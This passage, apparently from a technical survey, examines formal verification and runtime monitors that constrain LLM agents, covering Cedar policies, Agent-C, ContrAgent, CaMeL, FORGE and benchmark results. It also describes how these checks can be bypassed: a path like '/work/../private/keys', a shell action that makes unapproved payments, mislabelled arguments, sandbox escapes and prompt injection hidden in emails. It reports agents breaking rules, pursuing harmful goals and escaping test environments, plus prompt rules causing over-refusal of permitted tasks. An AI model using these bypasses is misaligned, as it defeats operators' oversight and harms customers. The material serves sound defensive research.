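For tool calls, the policy checks only which tool the agent uses, so a shop that put its refund tool on the approved list would get no check on the amount. The file rule may also have a gap. The final theorem expresses it with a function called StartsWith, applied to the file's path and the name of the workspace folder. If StartsWith only compares text, as its name suggests, then the path "/work/../private/keys" passes the test for the folder "/work" although it leads out of the folder. Other code would have to resolve such paths before the check.

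The experiments also do not measure whether an agent inside the verified layer completes its tasks. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found no approach that was sound, complete and scalable, accounted for the meaning of the text, and preserved usefulness. Containment verification fits that finding, since it achieves soundness at the boundary partly by ignoring the meaning of everything the model writes. The theorem therefore does not cover harm done through what the agent tells people.

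### What has to be true outside the proof

The theorem is about events in a mathematical description. To apply it to a running system, Moon and Varshney assume effect exclusivity, meaning that the agent can affect the world only through the layer's typed actions. If every external effect corresponds to an event in the description, then all of them obey the policy.

Designers cannot take effect exclusivity for granted, because it can fail in many ways. The agent's code might call Python functions directly, or open a network connection that the layer's developers forgot about. A bug in the operating system can also break it. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that came to light in April 2026 after nearly a decade and could give an ordinary program full control of a machine. Agents also got out of test environments in 2026 that their developers had meant to contain them.

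Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified layer inside a sandbox, which confines the whole process at the operating-system level. They classify sandboxing as an "empirical" safeguard and containment verification as a "universal" one. The labels are fair for actions that pass through the layer, but the universal guarantee covers only those typed actions. It can't replace a sandbox if the agent finds a way around the layer.

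They also argue that their guarantee, unlike those based on training or monitoring a model's reasoning, does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem but less clearly true of the deployed system, because a flaw in the sandbox does no damage until someone finds it, and capable models are good at finding flaws. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) starts from the observation that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in most software. A weak agent might run for years without noticing a flaw in the sandbox. Replacing it with a stronger one makes effect exclusivity more likely to fail, even if the layer's code stays the same.

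The proof also depends on an accurate description of the running code. Moon and Varshney reduce the risk of a mismatch by generating the Python program from the verified Dafny source, so no separately written program can diverge from the model. The trusted base still includes the Dafny compiler, a small piece of connecting code, the policy, and the relations R and Q. The description leaves out timing, concurrency (several things happening at once) and hardware faults.

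The gap is wider when people model code that already exists. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the company's toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs and race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order in which simultaneous operations finish. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, consider this an excellent way to find bugs. But a proof about a model of the toolkit applies only to the model, and the toolkit may still behave differently. Wayne (2026), commenting on the same episode in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, similarly points out that a correct design in TLA+, a language for describing designs, does not automatically become correct code.

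### How one shell command empties the guarantee

Even if effect exclusivity holds, the theorem is worthless if the interface allows too much. Suppose the shop wants its agent to produce sales reports, so it adds a third action, Shell(text), which runs any command. The model could then return a command that connects to the payment company and sends $350 to customer 312 without approval.

The layer runs the command and emits the event Ran(text). The policy restricts only events of the form Pay(c, x), so this step satisfies it. R1, R2 and R3 all hold and Dafny accepts the proof, even though the command has sent the money. The payment did pass through the boundary, but the event Ran(text) doesn't identify it as a payment.

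A rule about shell commands is hard to write because it would have to determine from a command's text whether running it will make a payment, and no program can determine in general what another program will do. Allowing only a short list of exact commands would work, but it would replace the shell with a few narrow actions. The shop could also run commands on a machine without payment credentials or network access. That may be the best solution in practice, although the sandbox would then be protecting the money and the theorem would contribute very little.

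Moon and Varshney draw the same conclusion, that the guarantee weakens as the interface widens. They see this as a reason for developers to put more effort into designing interfaces. That seems feasible for a support agent with a handful of tools. It is much harder for a coding agent, which has to run programs it has just written. In Bolin's account of Codex, the shell tool accepts arbitrary commands, and the theorem's guarantee does not hold for an agent that can run them.

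Wider interfaces also require longer proofs, because each action type adds cases. Moon and Varshney name LangChain, a much larger framework, as a next step. They have not yet shown that the method works for dozens of action types.

### Checking a workflow before it runs

Developers often avoid some of this difficulty by restricting the agent to a workflow, a graph that fixes which steps can follow which. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts such graphs from programs written in four common agent frameworks and checks them without running the agent.

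One of Agentproof's examples is an agent that sorts incoming email. A developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary messages but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. Urgent messages still get answers, but replies to ordinary ones are never sent. A monitor would not flag this, because no forbidden action occurs. Agentproof finds the dead end by following the connections from step to step, and prints the path that leads to it.

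The tool can also check whether a human always approves a sensitive action. It deletes every human step from the graph, then searches from the start. If the sensitive action is still reachable, some path avoids human approval. For rules about order, the tool combines the graph with a small state machine, much like Schneider's security automata, and explores every combination of graph position and machine state. Checking the structure of a graph with 5,000 steps took about a tenth of a second.

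Like Moon and Varshney's theorem, these checks hold for every decision the model might make, because they follow every branch. Following every branch can also produce false alarms about paths that never occur in practice.

Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves and seeded with representative mistakes. Five had structural defects such as dead ends, and ten broke a rule that requires a human step. The results show that the tool can find such mistakes, but not how often real workflows contain them. The researchers also consider some of the ten missing human steps debatable, since a low-risk task may not need one.

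Several of the checks are weaker than their names imply. The rule behind the 55% figure requires only that a human step exist somewhere in the graph, so a workflow that asks for approval after paying would pass. For one of the frameworks, the tool recognises human steps by looking for "human" in their names, so a step called "humanize_reply" would presumably count. Another rule, labelled "deploy approval", requires an approval after each deployment and before the next one, so an agent that deploys once and never gets approval would not violate it.

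*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to check more of a workflow's content. A language model annotates each step with preconditions, which must hold before the step, and postconditions, which should hold after it. Lean then verifies that earlier steps establish everything later steps need. The check fails, for example, if a step reads a field that no previous step has filled in.

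Wang and colleagues' proof assumes that if a step's preconditions hold, the model can carry out the step so that its postconditions hold too. This is almost the reverse of havoc, the assumption in Moon and Varshney's proof, which holds even if the model does the opposite of its instructions. Wang and colleagues prove that the instructions fit together, provided that the model follows them. They check their assumption by examining each run afterwards with Lean, with Python programs, or with a language model as judge where a condition exists only in ordinary language. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), a follow-up, uses the same division to reward agents during training.

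Lean4Agent is mainly useful for making agents work better. It had a language model write several candidate workflows and compared those that passed verification with those that failed, using five models, 50 hard software problems and 100 questions about AI papers. The workflows that passed did better by 14.80% on the software problems and 9.07% on the questions. Well-written workflows are probably more likely both to pass and to succeed, so verification may serve as a quality filter. A method that uses the results to revise workflows added another 7.47% on the software problems.

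| Work | Assumption about the model | What the check covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moon and Varshney | may return any typed action | events, arguments and state at the boundary |
| Xavier and colleagues | may take any branch of the graph | order of steps, dead ends, human steps |
| Wang and colleagues | carries out each step as instructed | whether each step has what it needs |

A more basic limit of workflow checks is that someone must fix the workflow in advance. An agent that runs in an ordinary loop has no such workflow. Its graph is one model step with an arrow to every tool and an arrow back from each, so any order of tool calls is a path through it. Agentproof would report that the shop's agent can issue a refund without approval, as it would for any such agent with a refund tool. The plan "verify the customer, ask for approval, pay" appears only in text that the model writes during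 the run, not in the graph.

Some frameworks also let an agent add new steps or other agents while it works. Xavier and colleagues point out that the earlier results then no longer apply unless the tool checks the new graph. The developer could make the shop's graph pass by putting a human step before the refund tool, but that step would act as a monitor. Moon and Varshney's theorem doesn't depend on a plan, because it covers every sequence of actions.

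### What the proof costs

For a long time, the main objection to verifying such a layer was the effort involved. Anthropic notes that formal verification used to require years of expert work. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that took about 20 person-years to verify. A shop that changes its refund rules every few months couldn't verify each change at that pace. As recently as May 2026, Yao (2026) wrote in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that verified code was still so expensive that companies rarely used it in production.

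Proving code correct has quickly come to take less effort since language models began to write proofs. *Can we secure AI with formal methods?*, a research roundup from late 2025, reports that off-the-shelf models succeeded at writing verified code 27% of the time in Lean, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust code) and 82% in Dafny. On an older task, proving existing Dafny programs correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Dafny was therefore a sensible choice for PocketFlow.

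In October 2026, Anthropic reported a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), but nobody has to read them because a proof checker verifies every line mechanically. They apply to the compiled machine code, so the compiler does not have to be trusted.

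EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only 239 specified entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of a Linux system on a RISC-V processor. Within those limits, the programs cannot crash or misuse memory. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing had missed.

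Verifying an agent's layer is less routine than verifying the libraries. "Never crashes" means much the same for every program, and the libraries already had automated tests that the project could convert into formal specifications. OpenNET describes this conversion as automatic. A shop's refund policy has no existing test to convert, and a layer that never crashes might still pay every refund requested. Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions.

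Verifying the layer now takes only a few million tokens and a few seconds of checking, so a team can practically do it again whenever the rules change. However long the proof is, the staff who know the business read only the policy, which is a single line for the shop's refunds.

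## Rules about single actions and about their order

A policy has to be written in a language that a monitor can evaluate, and the language limits which rules the policy can include. In the simplest languages, a rule can refer only to the arguments of the current call. In richer languages, a rule can also refer to earlier calls, but the monitor then needs information about those calls.

### One call at a time

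Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a monitor of the simplest kind. Agents on its AgentCore platform send their tool calls through a gateway, which checks each call against policies written in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security and compliance teams can change these policies without modifying the agent's code.

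A Cedar policy specifies who is asking, which tool they want to use and under what conditions. With the long identifiers shortened, the shop's limit for refunds without approval looks like this:

```
permit (principal, action == "refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 200 };
```

The gateway denies any call that no policy permits. A policy can also begin with "forbid", and a forbid always overrides a permit, so the order of the policies makes no difference. Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests, so every evaluation finishes, usually very quickly. If the policies would deny a tool whatever its arguments, the gateway leaves it off the list of tools it gives the agent.

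One of AWS's examples permits bulk discounts for platinum customers who order at least 50 items, except on limited editions. The customer's tier comes from a login token, which the model can't alter, but the model fills in the quantity and the product types as arguments. The policy reliably rejects a quantity of 20, but if the model labels a limited edition as a standard product, the exception doesn't apply and the discount goes through. Another example forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order, and the order date is also an argument of the call. Such rules work only if the tool compares the arguments with the shop's records.

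### What analysis can prove about the rules

Because Cedar is so restricted, a program can translate policies into logical formulas and answer questions about every possible request at once. A solver checks whether a policy can ever permit anything by looking for a request that meets its conditions. AWS gives the example of a refund policy that requires the customer's tier to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". No request can satisfy this, and the policy's writer presumably meant "or". The opposite mistake is a discount policy for orders of "at least 100 or fewer than 100" items, which permits everything.

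The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. Suppose the old version permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless they include a limited edition. A developer changes the exception so that it applies only to limited editions *and* quantities above 200. If q is the quantity and L means that the order includes a limited edition, the two versions are:

old: q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬L

new: q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(L ∧ q > 200)

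The solver finds that the new version permits some requests that the old one denies, namely those where L holds and 50 ≤ q ≤ 200, such as an order for 73 units of a limited edition. It finds no requests that only the old version permits. The extra condition therefore makes the policy more permissive, although it looks like a restriction.

AWS's *Prove It, Part 2* describes similar checks that run before deployment and catch policies that allow everything, deny everything or have no effect. These checks can't determine whether $200 is the right limit.

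### What one call leaves out

A policy at this gateway can read the caller's identity and the arguments of the current call, and according to AWS's *Schema constraints* it has no access to other context. It can therefore enforce the shop's identity rule if the login token records that the customer is verified, but it can't stop an agent from paying the same customer five refunds of $200 without approval. Each refund is within the limit, and the fifth call contains no record of the other four.

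The shop could have the refund tool keep a running total and refuse the fifth request itself. That would work, but part of the policy would then be in the tool's code, which the analysis of Cedar policies doesn't cover.

### Triggers, predicates and responses

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a more flexible language in which each rule has a trigger, a set of predicates and a response. In one rule, the trigger is a planned bank transfer, the predicate is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation.

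The predicates are Python functions that can read the user's request and the run so far, but a programmer has to write the logic for using that history by hand for each rule. When a rule is triggered, AgentSpec can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a predefined action, or have the model reconsider. Having the model reconsider guarantees nothing by itself. AgentSpec allows any call that triggers no rule, which is the opposite of Cedar's default.

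Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent:

- **Code.** They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions and report that the rules prevented over 90% of unsafe executions. By their own counts, the agent tried to run code 422 times and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code never contained the flaw in question. On inspection, the researchers let 58 of the flagged programs run because they were harmless.
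- **Robots.** Without rules, an agent controlling a robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With rules it carried out none in any of ten categories, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.
- **Driving.** A self-driving system complied with traffic law in every run of eight scenarios in which it had previously broken it.

Evaluating the predicates took one to three milliseconds, which is negligible for agents that take 10 to 25 seconds per task. The researchers wrote the coding rules from descriptions of the risks in the test set and took the driving rules from earlier work on the same scenarios. The results therefore show that AgentSpec can express the necessary rules once people know what can go wrong, but they provide much less evidence about risks that nobody has described.

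### Order as a formula

Linear temporal logic offers a general way to write rules about order, so that programmers don't have to code each one separately. It describes each step of a trace by its atomic propositions, basic statements such as "the agent pays a refund at this step". Agents' runs end, so monitors use a version for finite traces called LTLf. Besides "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), it has four operators:

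- X φ: there is a next step, and φ holds there.
- F φ: φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ: φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ: ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

Let v mean that an identity check succeeds at this step, and r that the agent pays a refund. The rule "no refund before identity is verified" is then

(¬r U v) ∨ G ¬r

The left half forbids refunds until a check succeeds. "Until" also requires the check to succeed eventually, but a customer who only asks about opening hours never needs one. The right half therefore allows conversations in which no refund occurs.

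Any LTLf formula can be turned into a finite automaton, which a monitor can easily run. The automaton for this formula has three states and starts in "unverified". The table shows which state follows each kind of step.

| Current state | Identity check succeeds | Refund | Any other step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unverified | verified | violated | unverified |
| Verified | verified | verified | verified |
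| Violated | violated | violated | violated |

In one example run, the agent looks up the customer, verifies the customer's identity and pays a refund. The automaton stays in "unverified" after the lookup, moves to "verified" after the identity check and stays there after the refund, so the run obeys the rule.

In another run, the agent looks up the customer, pays the refund and only then verifies identity. The automaton goes from "unverified" to "violated" when the agent pays the refund. The later check doesn't change this, because no transition leaves "violated".

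That is the result of checking a log afterwards. A live monitor computes the next state before the tool runs, so it can block the refund and keep the automaton in "unverified". If the customer then logs in, the same request will succeed.

However, the automaton records only that a check succeeded, not for which customer. Once customer 312 has logged in, a refund to customer 313 also passes. To prevent this, the rule has to compare the refund's arguments with the result of the earlier check.

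### Agent-C: rules that connect calls

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built Agent-C, whose rules can make this connection. In its language, P and P′ stand for tools, and φ₁ and φ₂ stand for conditions on the calls.

| Rule | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Forall(P, φ₁) | Every call to P satisfies φ₁. |
| Exists(P, φ₁) | Some call to P satisfies φ₁. |
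| Before(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂) | Before every call to P that satisfies φ₁, there is a call to P′ that satisfies φ₂. |
| After(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂) | After every call to P that satisfies φ₁, there is a call to P′ that satisfies φ₂. |
| Seq(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂) | The run contains a call to P that satisfies φ₁ and a later call to P′ that satisfies φ₂. |

The condition φ₂ can refer to both calls. In a Before rule, it can also use the output of the earlier call and facts from the tools' data, such as who placed an order. The tool developers supply small read-only functions that fetch these facts.

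One of the rules in Kamath and colleagues' tests concerns a retailer's support agent. Before the agent opens an order, it must have looked up the customer by email, and the customer it found must own that order. Agent-C translates such rules into first-order logic, which can make statements about all or some of the steps in a run. If Tₜ is the tool called at step t, xₜ its argument and yₜ its output, the core of the translation is:

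for every t with Tₜ = get_order, there is an earlier t′ with Tₜ′ = find_user and yₜ′ = owner(xₜ)

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of the run and uses the solver Z3 to check whether the record and the rules can both be true. Suppose a customer, Sofia Li, asks to return a camera, and the model tries to open the order without looking her up. The rule requires an earlier lookup, but the record contains none. Later steps can't change that, so Z3 finds a contradiction and Agent-C rejects the call. Agent-C would also reject the call if the agent had looked up a different customer, an error the three-state automaton could not detect.

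Agent-C can check an "after" rule, such as one requiring every opened file to be closed later, only when the agent tries to finish. Opening a file causes no contradiction, because the agent may still close it. If the file is still open when the agent tries to finish, Agent-C marks the run as having ended in an error. It cannot make the agent close the file, for the same reason that Schneider's monitor cannot make a seller deliver.

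### Finding a permitted call instead of refusing

Most monitors wait for a finished call and then allow or refuse it. Agent-C can intervene while the model is generating the call:

1. The model generates the name of a tool.
2. It generates the arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text where the tool needs a number, Agent-C discards only that argument and the model tries again.
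3. Once the call is complete, Agent-C fetches the facts it needs and queries Z3.
4. If the call complies with the rules, the tool runs. Otherwise Agent-C goes back to the point before the tool's name, and the model generates another call, with a penalty on repeating the same violation.

This works because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. When its most likely call breaks a rule, the system can try other likely calls. In Sofia Li's case, one of them is to look her up by email.

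Commercial providers don't reveal all these probabilities, so with GPT-5 and Claude, Agent-C has to request a whole new call after each rejection. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on a small open model. The agent complied fully with the rules under both, but going back within the call used up to 54% fewer output tokens. Both methods limit the number of attempts, and if all of them fail, the agent receives an error message, much like an ordinary refusal.

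Agent-C's guarantee is a theorem that if a run has complied so far and Agent-C returns a tool call, the run still complies with that call added. The proof covers each way the procedure can return a call. Either Z3 has confirmed that the call complies, or the procedure records an error message that appears in none of the rules. If Z3 runs out of time, Agent-C rejects the call.

The theorem depends on the functions that fetch facts, and Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime. This assumption will often be false in an ordinary shop, for example when a customer edits an order on the website while chatting with the agent.

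The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service at a retailer and an airline. They used its 165 ordinary tasks and added 34 in which the simulated customer wants something the rules forbid. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule.

| Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Either model with Agent-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retail, ordinary | 93.0% | 91.9% | 100% |
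| Airline, ordinary | 70.0% | 71.3% | 100% |
| Retail, adversarial | 23.5% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Airline, adversarial | 47.1% | 78.4% | 100% |

Across all tasks, Agent-C raised conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Task completion also rose slightly. As in Nguyen's experiment, the perfect score follows from the design. The harm figures are more independent, because the researchers listed the harmful calls for each adversarial task by hand. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful goal in 29.4% of the adversarial retail tasks, and with it, neither model did so in any task. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones would probably break fewer rules unaided.

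Kamath and colleagues also wrote the same policies in AgentSpec and tested them with open models. Average conformance was 37.8% without a monitor, 82.3% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Part of the gap between AgentSpec and Agent-C may come from how they wrote the AgentSpec rules, since AgentSpec predicates can in principle contain any Python code. Agent-C was slower. With one open model, ordinary tasks took an average of 480 seconds under Agent-C, compared with 409 under AgentSpec and 333 without a monitor.

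### Contracts for the agent and its surroundings

A refund may go wrong because the agent made a mistake or because the service that supplies refund limits returned an invalid limit. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, September 2026) presents ContrAgent, which uses contracts to separate these cases. A contract consists of an assumption A about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee G about the agent's behaviour, both written in LTLf. In the paper's example, A is that the service provides valid authorizations and G is that refunds stay within the authorized limit. An agent breaks the contract only if A holds and G does not.

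ContrAgent also distinguishes a broken guarantee from an unfinished one. Let c mean that the agent sends a confirmation. The guarantee that every refund is followed by a confirmation is G(r → F c), a liveness property, so ContrAgent lets the run continue after a refund. If the agent is about to finish without sending the confirmation, ContrAgent reminds it. If the session still ends without one, the contract fails. For guarantees that are safety properties, Xiao and colleagues prove that live monitoring and a later check of the log give the same verdict, provided the assumption holds.

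To save time, the monitor keeps only the formula that the rest of the run has to satisfy, instead of rereading the whole run at each step. The formula for the identity rule stays the same after a lookup, becomes "true" once an identity check succeeds, and becomes "false" if a refund comes first. For rules about quantities, such as "at most two transfers", the monitor keeps a separate counter, and the formula only compares it with the limit. With 38 to 65 contracts loaded, the monitor typically took about a tenth of a millisecond per check on a laptop.

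Xiao and colleagues tested this on SOPBench, which gives agents written procedures in seven areas of customer service. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

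Putting the rules in the prompt made the agent refuse many permitted tasks, especially when there were many rules. With ten or more rules, it completed only 18% of the permitted tasks. The prompt was also much less effective with a smaller model, which blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks. With ContrAgent, the smaller model still blocked 98%.

### Checking every order in advance

A live monitor can detect a bad interaction between two rules only when a run reaches the problem. AWS Greenlight, which Amazon released as a preview on 1 December 2026, checks for such problems beforehand. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes Greenlight as converting a company's guidelines into fixed rules and using proofs instead of repeated tests.

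Unlike the Cedar policies at the AgentCore gateway, Greenlight's rules can depend on what has already happened in a task, according to the analyst Frank Dickson, quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026). Before the rules take effect, a solver explores the orders in which the agent could call its tools and looks for any path that breaks a rule. It also searches for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as permission to read customer records and permission to email outside addresses. Agentproof runs a similar search but needs a fixed workflow, whereas Greenlight considers any order of calls.

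Dickson also mentions several limits and credits AWS's documentation with being open about them. The analysis assumes that tools return correct results, so if an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof doesn't cover the result. A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover others. The solver reaches no conclusion on some questions.

### What the propositions are computed from

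Each of these systems reasons correctly about propositions such as "verified" or "refund", but some program has to decide whether each proposition is true. In ContrAgent, that program checks tool names, arguments, results and counters, often by matching text patterns. Agent-C can also query the tools' data, but a developer has to write a function for every fact a rule depends on.

Small choices in these definitions can change what a rule allows. Xiao and colleagues write "refund only after a policy check" with the same formula as the identity rule, but their proposition becomes true as soon as the agent *calls* the check. The rule therefore allows a refund even if the check returns "not eligible". Adding a condition on the check's result would fix this.

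One of Agent-C's rules has a similar gap. The retailer's policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, which Kamath and colleagues explain as a gift card in the customer's account. Their formal condition checks only that the payment method is the original one or that its identifier contains the text "gift_card", so it would also accept somebody else's gift card, though the refund tool may well catch the mistake.

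Some rules are left out because no proposition is available to express them. For τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, Xiao and colleagues included only the 37 rules that a program can decide from tool names, arguments and the order of calls. They excluded rules that depend on facts from the database.

### Sequences that nobody listed

Even if every proposition is evaluated correctly, a monitor catches only violations that some rule describes. Xiao and colleagues ran their SOPBench contracts on 5,435 recorded runs known to be unsafe, and the contracts caught 75.1%. When they replaced the most influential proposition, whether the agent's main action had succeeded, with its true value in every run, detection rose only to 75.4%. They conclude that nearly all the misses came from gaps in the rules.

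For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the contracts blocked 98% of forbidden tasks in the live test but caught only 54.7% of the unsafe recorded runs. The difference is too large for the 98% to serve as an estimate of how complete the rules are.

Rules that list bad cases are especially likely to miss some. When Wang and colleagues had a language model write AgentSpec rules to protect sensitive files, some of the rules covered only the files in the examples and missed others in the same system folder. The rule they wrote themselves about pouring liquids instead lists the objects onto which the robot may pour, such as houseplants, so it blocks pouring onto a laptop even if nobody thought to forbid it.

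The same choice exists for rules about order. The rule "no email after opening the password file" forbids only one bad sequence. An agent can obey it and still leak the file by copying it to a shared folder and posting a link. The rule "nothing leaves the shop without approval" covers that leak too, as long as the monitor recognises that posting a link can send data outside the shop.

Broad rules block harmless actions too. The simplest order-based version of the shop's outside-address rule would forbid all outside email once the agent has read a customer's file. Since the agent reads customer files all day, it could no longer write to a supplier about a late delivery, even if the message contained no customer data. The harmless email and the leak can follow the same sequence of calls and differ only in where the text of the message came from.

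## Rules about where data came from

A monitor needs a record of where an email's text came from to tell a leak from a harmless message. Ordinary programs deliver every file, database row and incoming message to the agent, so they can record the source of each item as it arrives and pass that record along whenever the data moves. These records are the explicit state that a formal check requires.

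### Labels and how they combine

An information-flow label is a note of this kind. The shop could use two for confidentiality, Public and Customer. The expression a ⊑ b means that data with label a is no more sensitive than data with label b, so Public ⊑ Customer. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔, which here is simply the more sensitive one:

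Public ⊔ Customer = Customer

The monitor then enforces the outside-address rule by comparing labels. It allows an email to an outside address only if label(text) ⊑ Public. A message to a supplier about a late delivery, written from a purchase order, has the label Public, so the monitor allows it. If the agent adds a customer's order history, the label becomes Customer, and the monitor blocks the email to that same address.

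Labels can record trust as well, with Trusted ⊑ Untrusted because untrusted data needs more restrictions. They are a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. A system that tracks both gives each item a pair of labels and joins them separately. A reply based on a customer's record and a stranger's email gets

(Customer, Trusted) ⊔ (Public, Untrusted) = (Customer, Untrusted)

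This works well as long as ordinary programs move the data. A language model is harder to track, because its prompt is a single stream of text from many sources, and no outside program can determine which parts influenced a given sentence of the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists how to choose which parts of the prompt to label separately as an open problem. The cautious assumption is that everything in the prompt may have influenced everything the model writes. Under that assumption, once an agent has read one customer record, everything it writes gets the label Customer. The monitor then blocks the email about the late delivery, which makes the label rule as crude as the rule about order it was meant to replace.

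### CaMeL: keeping the data away from the planner

One solution is to keep most of the data out of the prompt of the model that decides what to do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an arrangement with two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and may use tools, but it never reads untrusted data. The quarantined model reads that data and has no tools. Its answers go into variables, which the privileged model can pass to tools by name without seeing their contents.

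CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns this arrangement into a small programming system. As *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains, CaMeL translates the user's request into a plan in a language like Python, and an interpreter carries out the plan. Suppose a member of staff asks the shop's agent to tell a customer when order 88 will arrive. The plan might be:

```
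order   = look_up_order(88)
message = latest_email(sender = order.courier)
date    = ask_quarantined("What is the delivery date?", message)
send_email(to = order.customer_email, text = date)
```

The privileged model finishes the plan before the courier's message is opened, so instructions an attacker has hidden in it can't change the plan. The quarantined model may follow those instructions, but it has no tools, so it can only return the wrong text as the "date".

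The quarantined model's answer can still do harm, because the plan will send whatever the model returns. CaMeL therefore tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. If the model's input included private notes about another customer, its answer would also carry the notes' restriction on who may read them, and a policy on the email tool could refuse to send it to the customer being emailed. The tags don't show whether the answer is true, so the email could still contain a false delivery date.

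The guarantee about the plan also holds only if the quarantined model does not control which steps run. If the plan contains "if the courier reports damage, issue a refund", whoever writes the courier's message can decide whether that branch runs.

Some tasks don't fit the design. For example, a member of staff might ask the agent to follow the return instructions in a supplier's email. The steps are in the untrusted text, so the privileged model cannot plan them without reading it. According to *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), the two-model arrangement suits simple applications such as summarising email, but its core limitation is that the privileged model cannot reason about content it is not allowed to see.

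### FORGE: a graph of what may have influenced what

CaMeL requires developers to build the agent around a plan. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) instead presents FORGE, a monitor that observes the agent from outside and leaves its reasoning loop unchanged. FORGE records messages, tool calls and tool results as events, and checks those that are actions, such as sending an email, before they take effect.

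FORGE does not simply list events by time, because when several agents work at once, an earlier event may have nothing to do with a later one. It uses a happens-before relation instead. The expression u ≺ v means that event u came before event v and may have influenced it. This is the case if:

- the same agent or tool produced u and then v;
- u is a message that an agent received before it produced v; or
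- u is a tool call and v is its result.

The relation ≺ is transitive, so if u ≺ v and v ≺ w, then u ≺ w. Suppose one of the shop's agents reads a customer's file while another emails a supplier. Unless a message or tool result links the two agents, the file is irrelevant to the email, and ≺ does not connect them.

Policies are written in Datalog, a logic language from database research in which "H :- A, B" means that H holds if A and B both hold. In Palumbo and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a document from another company, and the document contains a hidden instruction. Call the event that delivers this document v3. The agent then reads a confidential file, whose contents arrive in event v5. Finally, it tries to email someone outside the company, which is event v6. The policy is:

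```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

FORGE supplies the facts UntrustedInput(v3), SensitiveInput(v5) and ExternalSend(v6), and the graph shows that v6 depends on both v3 and v5. The first rule marks v3 as tainted, and the second carries the taint to v6. The next two rules mark v5 as secret and carry that label to v6. All three conditions of the last rule hold for v6, so FORGE blocks the email.

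The second and fourth rules are recursive, since each defines a property in terms of itself. This lets them follow chains of any length, such as from a file to one agent's summary, to a second agent's notes, to an email. Evaluation always finishes because the graph contains finitely many events and the rules can add only finitely many facts about them.

As in Cedar, a denial overrides any permission. If the rules derive neither Deny nor Allow, a default applies. The example policy blocks an outside email only if it is both tainted and secret, so it would let the shop's agent send a customer's file to an outside address if no untrusted text was involved. To express the shop's outside-address rule, a developer would have to delete Tainted(a) from the last line.

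The graph can also show which agent an approval belongs to. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on a system for assessing drug side effects, in which agents needed a supervisor's approval before querying a US government database. Their rule accepted an approval only if it was in the history of the same agent session. Without the rule, agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs. With it, they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct.

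FORGE's formal guarantee is that an action never runs if the policy derives a denial for it. It depends on two obligations:

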